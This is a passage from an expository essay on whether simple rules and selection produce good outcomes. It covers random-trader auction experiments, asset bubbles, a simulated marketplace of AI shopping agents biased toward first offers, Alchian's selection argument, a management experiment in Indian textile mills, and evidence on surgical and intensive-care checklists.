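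The no-loss rule still requires much less of traders than economic theory usually assumes. Tubaro points out that traders who follow it improve their position without maximising anything. A buyer who values a good at 10 and pays 9.90 has obeyed the rule, even if another seller would have accepted 4. Traders also don't need to know anything about supply or demand.

A market's efficiency depends on its rules as well as its traders' good sense. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* tests this by removing the assumption that random traders can keep drawing new offers. It reports that avoiding losses is then no longer enough for efficiency, and that the continuous double auction does better than the other sequential trading rules it compares. Learning also becomes much more valuable, whereas with repeated draws it slightly reduces efficiency. Gode and Sunder's traders could apparently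 do without learning partly because they could try again so often.

In his later defence, Sunder acknowledges that his traders can refuse offers and have the judgement to avoid losses. He considers this condition so weak that it hardly differs from requiring people to pay their bills. He then asks how much each market rule adds for traders like these.

Suppose a single unit is for sale and costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at some smaller amount *b*. If a lottery decides who gets it, someone in the crowd almost certainly wins, and when *b* is close to zero nearly the whole gain is lost. If the unit instead goes to the highest bidder, and each buyer bids a random amount between 0 and their own value, somebody in the crowd bids almost exactly *b*. The buyer who values the unit at 1 is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 1, so she loses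 with probability *b*, and the gain then falls by 1 − *b*. The expected loss is *b*(1 − *b*), which is never more than a quarter.

Selling to the highest bidder achieves at least 75% of the possible gain on average, even though everyone bids at random. The less a rival values the unit, the more gain is lost if that rival wins, but the less likely that is to happen. Sunder puts the minimum at 81% if sellers also make offers and everyone can keep trying, but at only 50% if trading stops after one round.

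Each trader has to know what one unit is worth to her, and the auction's rules compare these values even though no trader can see the others' values. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they helped the societies that used them. Smith designed his version, so the objection about hidden designers applies to it, but he didn't have to know any buyer's value to write the rules.

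### Good trades at the wrong price

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices converge to equilibrium, but this claim holds up less well. Prices among no-loss programs do narrow within a trading period, because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first, and the remaining traders can bid only within a smaller range. But the programs carry no information into the next period, so prices spread out again when it starts. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for the no-loss programs and 1.70 for people. The comparison slightly favours the people because it starts at their sixth period, after they had practised, but that probably doesn't explain all of a fivefold difference.

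Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that when supply and demand are lopsided, even the average price of random traders can be far from equilibrium. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and five buyers each value a unit at between 60 and 100. With twice as many sellers as buyers, competition should push the price down to 50. But no seller accepts less than 50, and nearly all the random asking prices are higher, so the average price ends up above 50. All five buyers still get a unit and the market realises every possible gain, but the sellers keep money that competition would have left with the buyers.

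Random traders do better if they can learn a little. Cliff and Bruten programmed traders to aim for a profit margin and adjust it after the latest offers and deals, and Duffy reports that these reach equilibrium in lopsided markets more reliably than random traders do. He also describes an experiment in which Brewer and colleagues replaced every unit as soon as somebody traded it, so that supply and demand never ran down. The random traders' prices wandered, while people's prices converged. The double auction can thus make up for traders' ignorance in deciding who trades, but the price will be stable and accurate only if traders learn something from each other's offers.

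### When the value is what others will pay

In all these markets, each trader has a private value to check an offer against. A share is different because its owner can resell it, so its value to her today depends partly on what someone else will pay tomorrow.

Smith and colleagues published the standard experiment on asset markets in 1988. According to Choo's *Asset Market Experiments*, the asset lasts 15 periods. In each period it pays its owner 0, 8, 28 or 60 with equal chance, an average of 24, and after the last payment it is worthless. Its expected value is 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and falls by 24 every period, to 24 in the last. No trader has secret information, and anyone can calculate the expected value. Yet prices among inexperienced traders typically start below it, climb far above it in the middle periods and crash near the end.

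The no-loss rule can't stop the price from rising far above the asset's expected payout. In period 8, the asset will pay 192 on average over the rest of its life, so a trader who buys it for 300 and keeps it should expect to lose 108. But if she thinks somebody will pay 320 in period 9, buying looks profitable, and the next buyer can reason the same way. The price can keep rising even if every trader refuses trades that they expect to lose money on. The traders base their estimates on the same recent prices, so their errors are correlated.

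Bubbles don't require much intelligence either. Duffy and Ünver wrote programs whose offers combined a random amount with the previous period's average price, and these produced bubbles and crashes similar to those of human traders. The programs had to be allowed to offer more than the expected dividends, because bubbles would have been impossible otherwise. A real exchange could hardly forbid such offers, because nobody knows a real company's future dividends.

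Choo's survey of later experiments suggests that bubbles were about as large in markets with more traders. Business executives produced them too. Bubbles were larger when traders had more cash relative to the value of the assets, and smaller when people traded in pairs or had been through the same market before.

A market can still correct a common mistake if a few of its members don't share it. Choo describes an experiment by Kluger and Wyatt based on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. Switching doors wins two times in three, but many people believe it makes no difference. If the prize is $100, the right to switch is worth about $67, but people who make the mistake would pay only $50. In markets of six traders, two who understood the puzzle were enough to bring prices close to the correct value, because they bid against each other. However, only about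 a quarter of the groups had two such traders, and the price was wrong in groups where almost everyone made the mistake.

### AI agents that buy from whoever answers first

Researchers can use AI shopping agents to test a market whose members share a bias. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which an AI agent represents each customer and each business. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular Mexican dish and has live music. It searches, exchanges messages with restaurants, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

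A purchase succeeds only if it includes everything the customer asked for. If it does, she gains twice the average price of the items, minus what she paid. Otherwise she loses what she paid. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and compared the total with the best possible.

When the agents received the three best-matching businesses for each request, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. Results were worse with an ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than simply picking the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and not checking for things like live music.

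Longer lists of search results made the choices worse. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but this brought no clear benefit.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is a bias towards the first proposal. Every model they tested tended to accept early offers, which they estimate gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. With a longer list, an agent is more likely to hear first from a business that doesn't suit the customer.

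The structure of this market did not make up for the bias. A double auction ranks the offers itself, so traders have less need to compare them. Here each agent had to do the comparing, and since all the models shared the bias, a good restaurant that answered slowly could not rely on other customers' agents to choose it. Sunder's analysis of auctions includes a very similar case, in which a seller accepts the first of ten random bidders and the one who values the good most misses out nine times in ten. Collecting the offers before choosing among them improves that bidder's chances.

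A marketplace could do the same by holding proposals back until several have arrived and then showing the cheapest first. That might help with price, and newer models may also be better at waiting and comparing. But the cheapest restaurant may not have the live music a customer wants. In the condition where the agents did best, the researchers had already found the three best matches for each request, and a real marketplace would have to build a search that can do that.

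## Indian textile mills and the claim that competition removes badly run firms

In the auction experiments, the market's rules produced the sensible results, and no trader ever went out of business. Selection pressure, by contrast, acts on the traders themselves, as when some restaurants close and others stay open. Economists have long argued that firms that survive some years of competition will be fairly well run, even if none of their owners could explain why.

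The argument has a modest version and an ambitious one, which are easy to confuse. An experiment in cotton mills near Mumbai later showed that a large, long-established firm can survive even when it is very badly run.

### The travellers from Chicago

The modest version comes from Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Textbooks of the time assumed that firms maximise their profits. Alchian objected that a firm which can't foresee the future has no way of doing this, because any action could turn out in many ways and the possible results of different actions overlap. Suppose a mill can buy a loom for plain cloth that will earn between 5 and 15, or a loom for patterned cloth that will earn between 0 and 25, depending on fashion. The second loom earns more on average but might earn almost nothing. The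 owner may prefer one loom, but nobody can say beforehand which will bring the larger profit.

Alchian therefore looked at results instead of intentions. A firm stays in business if it makes a profit, whatever reasoning or accident led to it. The profit only has to be positive, not as large as possible, so the firm only has to be better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which somebody wins even if all the runners are loafing.

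His best-known illustration has thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them efficient and far-sighted, although they were just lucky. If somebody then moves the petrol to a different road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, so the traffic changes even though no traveller has changed route. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing the travellers' reasons.

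The same thing can happen in an industry when wages rise. Suppose two kinds of mill make the same cloth and sell it for 240. The first uses 10 workers and has other costs of 100, and the second uses 6 workers and has other costs of 145. At a wage of 10, the first makes a profit of 40 and the second makes 35. At a wage of 15, the first loses 10 and the second still makes 5. Every owner could truthfully tell a survey that he never adjusts his workforce to wages, and the industry would still end up using fewer workers per loom.

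Alchian first assumed that businesspeople act at random, which he didn't believe, to see how much chance could explain. He then added imitation. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how he explains customary mark-ups and standard accounting ratios. They copy imperfectly, and some of the mistakes turn out to be improvements, so even a firm that only wants to imitate may innovate. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. A shopkeeper who adds the customary 30% to the wholesale price may therefore be following a good rule that neither she nor anyone she learned it from could justify.

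### Friedman's stronger claim

Milton Friedman published a more ambitious version in 1953, which Blume and Easley (2007) quote in *Market Competition and Selection*. He argued that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise profit. If firms that stray from the most profitable course disappear, economists can treat the remaining owners as if they had calculated that course, even if they never did. Stephen Enke had made a similar claim two years earlier, but only for the long run and for industries where firms really compete.

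Alchian's and Friedman's versions of the claim differ when no firm uses the best possible method. Suppose three mills can make a roll of cloth for 100, 110 and 120, and the best method would cost 80. Competition may push the price down until only the cheapest mill is left. That mill can then go on wasting 20 on every roll for decades because nobody has tried the better method. Alchian's argument covers this case, since the survivor beat its actual rivals. Friedman's doesn't, unless we add that somebody will sooner or later try the better method. Blume and Easley make the general point that selection can only work on behaviour that is present in the economy.

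Alchian doubted that firms could find the better method by trial and error. He compared the firm to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but might have to climb down before it can reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a mill that keeps only changes that pay at once will reject any change that costs money before it brings any in, so small steps can lead to a mediocre method as easily as to a good one.

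Trial and error works even less well when conditions keep changing. If an owner reorganises the weaving shed in the same year that cotton becomes cheaper, higher profits are weak evidence that the reorganisation worked. Alchian concluded that in a changing world a firm often learns only whether it has survived. The methods that work may still become apparent across the economy as a whole, because many firms try different things, but this doesn't help the firms that tried the wrong ones.

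### How much of survival is luck

A firm may survive for a long time through luck rather than good management. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which the players have no skill. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years and, if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand years. (An exact calculation gives closer to 80 and 8.)

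A mill that has lasted a century may have been well run, or it may have survived by chance because a very large number of mills started. To tell which, we would need to know how many started and how large their risks were. Owners and business writers mostly see the survivors, so they are likely to copy practices that had nothing to do with survival.

Competition removes firms that become insolvent, and maximising profit may not even be the best way to stay solvent. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose owners decide how much profit to reinvest and how much to pay themselves. Owners who want the highest expected value of their dividends will keep only a limited reserve in the firm. Suppose each year has a one in three chance of being bad, the reserve covers two bad years in a row but not three, and a good year refills it. The first run of three bad years then comes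 after 39 years on average, and the firm goes bankrupt although its owners did what textbook theory recommends. A firm that pays out less could outlive it.

### What survivors have to keep

Selection also works only if firms keep their methods, just as Alchian's story depends on his travellers keeping to their roads. Suppose an industry has 1,000 mills, and half of all possible methods lose enough money in a year to ruin a mill. If every mill keeps its method, 500 close in the first year and the other 500 are sound from then on. If every mill instead picks a new method at random each January, half of the remaining mills close every year, and the few left after several years are no better than the original 1,000.

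The economist Sidney Winter pressed this objection in the 1960s. Selection can improve an industry only if firms succeed because of behaviour that they repeat and keep as they grow. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter called this repeated behaviour a routine. A routine is a firm's regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, hiring weavers or ordering yarn, and it stays much the same while people come and go. Routines have the role in their theory that genes have in biology. Many routines are procedures, and together a firm's routines hold much of its institutional memory.

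Routines make selection possible, but they also make firms slow to change, because a firm that reliably repeats what worked last year will keep doing so after conditions have changed.

Even with stable routines, the best firms don't always win. Nelson and Winter built a model in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits, prices stay fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. As Blume and Easley explain, the profit maximisers grow fastest in this model and eventually dominate. But growing firms usually change prices, and Nelson and Winter saw that this could change which decision rule is most profitable. Suppose one kind of mill makes the best use of a rare grade of cotton. As these mills grow, they bid up its price, lose their advantage and shrink. Blume and Easley had earlier proved that an economy of this sort may never settle down, and that inefficient firms can drive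 out efficient ones.

### When markets reward accurate beliefs

Firms also raise money from investors, so it matters how well investors judge them. If markets gradually moved wealth to the people with the most accurate beliefs, badly run firms would find it harder to raise capital. Blume and Easley's survey identifies conditions under which markets move wealth this way.

The main condition is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a contract on every possible future event. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each year, one trader believes this, and another believes the chance is 50%. Each is certain that, over a very long time, the event will happen at about the rate she believes. She therefore sells her claims on money in futures with any other rate, which she considers impossible, and buys more claims on money in futures with her own. The event happens in about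 60% of years, so only the accurate trader's claims pay out. She eventually owns everything, provided that the traders are equally patient, however much either of them dislikes risk.

Real markets are incomplete, since nobody sells contracts on most of the things that could happen to a particular mill. In such markets, accurate traders can lose out to mistaken ones. If over-optimistic investors push up share prices, a sensible person may save less and spend more now. Her decision is right at those prices, but her wealth shrinks relative to the optimists', and eventually she has too little to affect the market.

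Mistaken traders can also earn more on average because they take larger risks, but a high average return doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose someone bets all her money on every toss of a coin, and each win pays three times the stake. Her average return is high, but the chance that she has any money left after ten tosses is less than one in a thousand.

The speed of selection matters as much as its direction. Two investors bet repeatedly, at the same prices, on the same event with a 60% chance. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their money is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor, so each divides her stake according to the probabilities she believes in. The accurate investor puts 60% on the event and 40% against it, and the mistaken one puts 50% on each. When the event happens, the accurate investor's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5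 = 1.2, and when it doesn't, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In a typical run of 100 rounds the event happens 60 times, so her relative wealth grows by a factor of 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5.

| Rounds | Typical lead over an investor who believes 50% | Typical lead over an investor who believes 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 500 | about 23,600 | 12.8 |

A lead of 7.5 typically takes 100 rounds to build, which is a century for a firm that makes its biggest decisions perhaps once a year. Even after 100 rounds, there is an 18% chance that the event has happened 55 times or fewer, which leaves the accurate investor behind. If the investor who believes 50% starts with nine-tenths of the money, she still has more than half after 100 typical rounds. Smaller errors last much longer, as the right-hand column shows.

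Differences in patience can easily outweigh the advantage. If the accurate investor reinvests 96% of her wealth each round and the mistaken one reinvests 99%, she typically has only about a third as much as the mistaken one after 100 rounds. Anyone who took wealth as a sign of good judgement would pick the wrong investor.

So in theory, badly run firms can last a very long time. Finding out how badly run they are, and whether a few simple rules would help them, requires experiments.

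### Seventeen firms near Mumbai

An economist with great faith in competition would say that if a firm looks badly run but has survived, its methods probably suit its circumstances. Where wages are low, for instance, mending faulty cloth may be cheaper than preventing the faults. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter* (2013) by introducing better management practices at randomly chosen Indian textile plants and measuring whether the plants did better.

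In a 2011 working paper on the same experiment, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report that they offered free consulting to 66 firms with between 100 and 1,000 employees in two textile towns in Maharashtra, and 17 accepted. These firms wove cotton cloth in 28 plants and had typically been in business for 20 years. They employed an average of about 270 people, which put them in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by size. Families owned all of them, and every director was a family member.

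Waste, tools and machinery often blocked the factory floor. The firms held about four months' supply of yarn, much of it unlabelled, and didn't know they had some of it. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* that 19% of the factory workforce only checked and mended cloth.

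Before the experiment, 93% of the plants that would receive help recorded quality defects. But only 29% looked at the records daily or sorted them by type of defect, and none had a standard way of analysing them and acting on the result. Most of these firms fell short of sanity because they wrote their errors down but didn't go on to use the records.

The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to a treatment group and 6 to a control group. They could collect detailed performance data from only 20 plants, 14 in treatment firms and 6 in control firms. A large international consultancy spent a month in each of these plants, examining its management and setting up measurements. The consultants stayed in the treatment plants for four more months to help managers introduce new practices. Afterwards they visited both groups occasionally to collect data and gave only light advice.

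The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices fell into five areas:

- *Factory operations*: servicing the looms regularly, recording why machines broke down, and keeping the floor tidy.
- *Quality control*: recording defects by type, and going through the records every day.
- *Inventory*: recording yarn stocks daily, labelling and sorting the yarn, and setting limits on how much to hold.
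- *Staff*: written job descriptions, and bonuses for good performance.
- *Sales and orders*: tracking each order against its delivery date, and working out what each design costs to produce.

Nothing on the list required unusual insight, and the firms didn't buy machines or hire workers to carry it out during the study. The daily quality meeting shows how the practices worked. When a loom develops a fault, it puts the same flaw into every length of cloth. Previously, the menders repaired the cloth day after day but had no means of getting the loom fixed and no incentive to try, so the fault often lasted for weeks. Under the new rule, the fault appeared in the day's figures and the managers dealt with it at the next day's meeting, without anyone there having to judge cloth better than before.

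### What the practices changed

The treatment plants used about 26% of the 38 practices at the start and 63% by the end. The control plants, which received only the month of diagnosis, gained about 12 percentage points.

According to J-PAL, output in the treatment plants rose by 9.4% and productivity by 16.6% within the first year, and quality defects fell by roughly half. Yarn stocks fell by about 16% according to the working paper, whose estimates are generally lower than the published ones. Owners found old yarn they had forgotten, sold some of it and sent samples of the rest to their designers to use in new cloth. J-PAL reports an estimated profit gain of about $325,000 per plant per year. The consulting would have cost around $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

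The profit figure is the weakest of these. The owners wouldn't show their internal accounts and told the researchers they under-reported profits to avoid tax. The researchers therefore had to estimate the gain from changes in defects, stocks and output, which they could measure more directly. Much of that data came from machine logs.

Seventeen firms is a small sample, even with about 100 weeks of data from each plant. To check that chance hadn't produced the results, Bloom and colleagues compared the actual assignment of firms with all 12,376 ways of choosing 11 treatment firms out of 17. An effect as large as the one they found on defects would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Output rose in all 14 treatment plants. The consultants were measuring the success of their own work, so a member of the research team visited about every other month to compare the figures with what was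 happening in the factories. Attention alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because the control plants also had consultants on site and people there didn't know they were in the control group.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other firms, because three-quarters of those the consultancy approached didn't take part. They were similar to the volunteers in size and management quality, but the owners who agreed may have been more willing to change. The experiment is still strong evidence against the idea that these mills had already found the methods that suited them, because preventing defects turned out to be better than mending them even though wages in the two towns were just as low as before.

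### Why nobody had done it before

Every two months, the consultants recorded why each plant had not adopted each missing practice. They asked in a fixed order whether something outside the firm, such as labour law, prevented it, whether anyone at the plant had heard of the practice, whether the present staff could carry it out, and whether the owner thought it would be profitable.

The owners had usually heard of common practices, such as measuring defects, but didn't think these would increase profits. They had often never heard of less common ones, such as daily meetings and limits on inventory. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative, since it rests partly on what owners said and how consultants interpreted it. But some firms that turned down the free consulting also said they didn't need help with management.

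Many owners argued that their quality was as good as that of other local firms, which may well have been true. Like a runner in Alchian's race, an owner who compares himself with his neighbours learns whether he is keeping up. If they all mend cloth that they needn't have spoiled, he will conclude that nothing is wrong. Because the owners' errors were correlated, even a survey of the whole district would have confirmed each of them in his mistake.

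Competition could still have helped if one well-run mill had grown and taken the others' customers. IGC (2011), a policy brief from the International Growth Centre, explains why this didn't happen. Members of the owning family held all the senior posts, so the number of men available in the family limited how far a firm could grow. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he hadn't expanded because he had "no sons, no brothers". New firms struggled to raise money, and heavy tariffs kept out foreign cloth.

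Owners had reason to rely on relatives, because a plant manager could steal yarn or cloth, and without good records an owner in Mumbai might not find out. The new practices made theft easier to detect, and the researchers noticed that owners began to delegate more, though the consultants had not advised it. Typically, an owner cut factory visits from daily to three times a week and let the plant manager hire weavers and award small bonuses. Owners could now rely partly on daily stock figures instead of family trust. J-PAL reports that in the three years after the experiment began, the treatment firms opened more new plants than the control firms. Better procedures may therefore have strengthened selection by letting the better-run firms grow.

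The problem isn't limited to India or to family firms. The working paper cites a study of American plants that make simple products such as cement, ice, white bread and oak flooring. Plants at the 90th percentile of productivity were about twice as productive as those at the 10th. Some of these goods are costly to transport, which protects local producers much as tariffs protected the mills. In a survey that scored firms' management from 1 to 5, American manufacturers averaged 3.33 and Indian ones 2.69, and India had many more firms with very low scores. This is consistent with stronger competition removing the worst firms and leaving large differences among the rest, although education and access to credit could also explain part of the gap.

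Good management does seem to help firms survive. The economist Michela Giorcelli reported in 2019 on Italian firms that were eligible in the 1950s for an American programme of training trips for managers. An unexpected budget cut excluded some of them, which left a natural comparison group. The firms that sent managers to the United States were more likely to survive, and their sales and productivity were higher for at least 15 years. The programme also gave some firms modern machines, but their benefits faded sooner. Competition in Italy therefore favoured the better-run firms, but those firms had acquired their better practices through a government programme.

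The mills had typically competed for two decades without acquiring rules that consultants could introduce in a few months. Engineers and managers in other countries had worked out those rules over many years of factory experience, which gives some force to the objection that the wisdom has only moved elsewhere. But a manager in Maharashtra could use the rules without repeating that experience. The mills had lacked somebody to bring the rules in and persuade an owner to try them.

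### Nine years later

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last*, went back to the firms nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the control plants.

Practices had spread widely within firms and hardly at all between them. The copying within firms began during the original study, when owners of treatment firms carried the new methods over to five other plants that received no consulting. Those plants increased their use of the 38 practices by about 17.5 percentage points. An owner had seen the figures from his first plant and could order the same changes at his second. A rival had neither advantage. He could see a neighbour's new building, but not the managers' daily morning meetings about faulty looms.

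This is a serious difficulty for Alchian's account, in which imitation takes the place of heredity. Imitators copy what they can see, and the most useful routines in a mill are nearly invisible from outside. If rivals don't copy a good routine, it can spread through the industry only as fast as its owner's firm grows, and a shortage of sons and brothers was already limiting that growth.

The most common reasons given for dropping practices were that the plant manager had left and that the directors lacked time. Bloom and colleagues take this as a sign of how much depends on key employees. A weaver or a clerk can follow a stock rule without understanding it, but somebody has to keep asking for the stock figures. When the manager who asked for them leaves, a successor who never saw the yarn store before the daily counts began can easily think they are a waste of time.

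## Checklists in hospitals

The practices that helped the Indian mills were mostly things to record and check. Hospitals use checklists too, and researchers have studied their effect on hundreds of thousands of patients. Unlike the mill managers, surgical teams already know most of what is on their list. *Safer and faster*, a study of a checklist for dental implants, points out that clinicians make errors even when they know how to prevent them. Every surgeon knows she should operate on the correct knee, but her memory may fail, and the nurse who notices may not dare to interrupt.

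### What the list contains

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, after surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and safety specialists had helped to write it. It has 19 items, and the team pauses three times to go through them. *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance* and *The surgical time-out* describe the pauses:

- *Sign In*, before the anaesthetic. Two members of staff independently confirm the patient's name, the operation, the part of the body and the consent form. The team also checks that it is ready to give the anaesthetic.
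- *Time Out*, before the first cut. Everyone confirms the planned operation and its critical steps.
- *Sign Out*, before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The team checks its counts, for example of swabs, and makes sure the plan for later care is clear.

A checklist could work by prompting memory. In Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*, Peter Pronovost, a critical-care doctor who did the best-known early research on hospital checklists, says they improve recall and make the minimum expectations clear. A checklist could also give junior staff permission to object. A nurse who thinks the surgeon is about to open the wrong knee would normally have to interrupt him, but if the list requires everyone to confirm the side, she only has to answer a question. Finally, a checklist could make omissions visible, since anyone can see an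 empty box.

These effects depend on different conditions. A surgeon working alone could jog her memory with a card in her pocket. Permission to object does little if senior doctors punish people who use it, and making omissions visible helps only if staff tick the boxes truthfully and somebody looks at them.

### Eight hospitals and a province

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) made the list famous. The study took place in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the list and 3,955 after, all of whom had operations other than heart surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

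These percentages correspond to about 56 deaths before and 32 after, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the list. Pronovost himself was sceptical of such a large effect. The blog post *Surgical checklists as a strategy to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Respectful Insolence, 2009) quotes a press report in which he suggested that the participants already supported the idea.

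Within weeks, Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide eventually used the list or expressed interest in it. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this requirement as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared three months before the list with three months after it at each of 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations in all.

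| | Before the list | After the list |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Eight hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Ontario: deaths among inpatients | 1.71% | 1.58% |
| Ontario: complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

None of Ontario's changes in the table is statistically significant. The death rate hardly fell even among inpatients, who were about as likely to die as the patients in the eight hospitals. This suggests that Ontario's results weren't simply due to its patients being too healthy to benefit, though most of them went home the same day.

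The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out a halving of deaths across the province, but they don't show that the list is useless. If the small fall in the table was real, it amounts to about 60 lives saved in three months, which would be an excellent result for a one-page form.

### Why the results differ

Weak study design probably explains a good part of the difference. People often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals improve over time for many reasons. Successes are also easier to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after they adopted the list and three had significantly more. A researcher at one of those six could have published a favourable paper about checklists.

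The Ontario study also compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, without a control group. However, Urbach and colleagues point out that surgical results tend to improve over time anyway, which should have made the checklist look better than it was. Their figures on complications are weaker than those on deaths because they come from administrative records, which can miss complications and misclassify them much more easily than deaths.

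Another explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the list in 99% or 100% of operations. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial. At one Dutch hospital where the list was compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

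The odds of death at the Dutch hospital fell by 77% among patients whose list was complete and did not fall among the others. The list could have caused this difference, but so could staff completing it less often for sicker patients. Suppose a hospital performs 800 planned operations with a death rate of 0.5% and 200 emergency operations with a death rate of 5%, and the list has no effect. Staff complete it in half of the planned operations but, because they have less time, in only a tenth of the emergencies. On average, 3 of the 420 patients with a complete list die (0.7%), compared with 11 of the other 580 (1.9%). The first rate is lower only because a smaller share of those patients are emergencies. Urbach and colleagues also think that such selection explains much of the poor result among patients without a full list.

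A completed form doesn't reliably show what the team did. If the team goes through the list before the first cut and finds that nobody has given the antibiotic, the anaesthetist can still give it. If a nurse fills in the form that afternoon, leaving that box blank is too late to help this patient, though it may help the next one if somebody acts on it. But a tick added that afternoon, even a false one, counts as much towards the hospital's published percentage of completed forms as one made before the operation, so staff can raise the percentage without checking anything.

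Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating theatres, so they could not tell how often staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. This is therefore a plausible but untested explanation of the Ontario result.

Ontario's hospitals also adopted the list because the ministry planned to publish their use of it, and people may follow a rule less carefully when they haven't chosen it. The evidence for this is mixed. Hospitals that started early, and were presumably keener, did no better than those that started late. But the province required no formal team training. Most of the other studies that found large effects combined the list with extensive training or used a much longer set of checks, and where there was training, it may have caused much of the improvement.

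### What Michigan added to the list

An earlier programme in Michigan helps to separate the effect of a checklist from the effects of whatever accompanies it. Intensive-care doctors often insert a central line, a thin tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. Pronovost and colleagues asked doctors to follow five steps: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, cover the patient fully with sterile drapes and wear sterile clothing, prefer a vein below the collarbone, and remove lines the patient no longer needs.

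The programme eventually covered 103 intensive-care units. Before it began, the units averaged 7.7 bloodstream infections per 1,000 catheter days (one catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The average fell to 2.3 within three months and 1.4 after eighteen. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half of the units reported no infections.

Nichols, in *Reality Check for Checklists*, recalls that press reports credited "simple checklists". Pronovost and several colleagues disagreed. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009) describes a complex effort to change hospitals' culture and organisation, which used feedback and reputation and shifted power between staff. A passage quoted in Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010) calls the emphasis on checklists a distraction. Hospitals also have to measure results, report them back to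 staff, and change the workplace culture.

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) gives the fullest account of these other ingredients. A nurse watched each insertion, recorded whether the doctor followed the steps, and had authority to stop the procedure, which reversed the usual hierarchy. Nurses feared having their "heads bitten off", and doctors feared looking stupid in front of colleagues. The programme's leaders told nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever called, but some got doctors to stop by threatening to. Some doctors phoned to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution among the nurses.

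Each unit also sent in its infection figures every month and could compare its rate with the anonymous rates of the other units. Many intensive-care staff had regarded these infections as a normal part of the job, a view that was hard to maintain when other units had none. If a unit sent no data, the programme's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed they asked the unit to withdraw, though none did.

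Peer pressure also helped. Forty units signed up at first, and others followed until the programme covered 85% of the state's intensive-care beds. At workshops of up to 500 people, staff discussed, among other things, how to deal with colleagues who ignored the rules. Each unit wrote its own checklist around the five steps, which probably made the checklist easier to accept.

Ontario's hospitals published how often they used the checklist, while Michigan's units reported how many patients became infected. Staff can raise reported checklist use just by ticking boxes, but that doesn't lower the infection count. However, Dixon-Woods and colleagues say they can't rule out that some units under-reported infections.

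The paper's account of why the programme worked is an informed reconstruction. Two of its authors had led the programme, but nobody had studied the wards while it was running, so the account can't show how much each ingredient contributed.

### England tries to match Michigan

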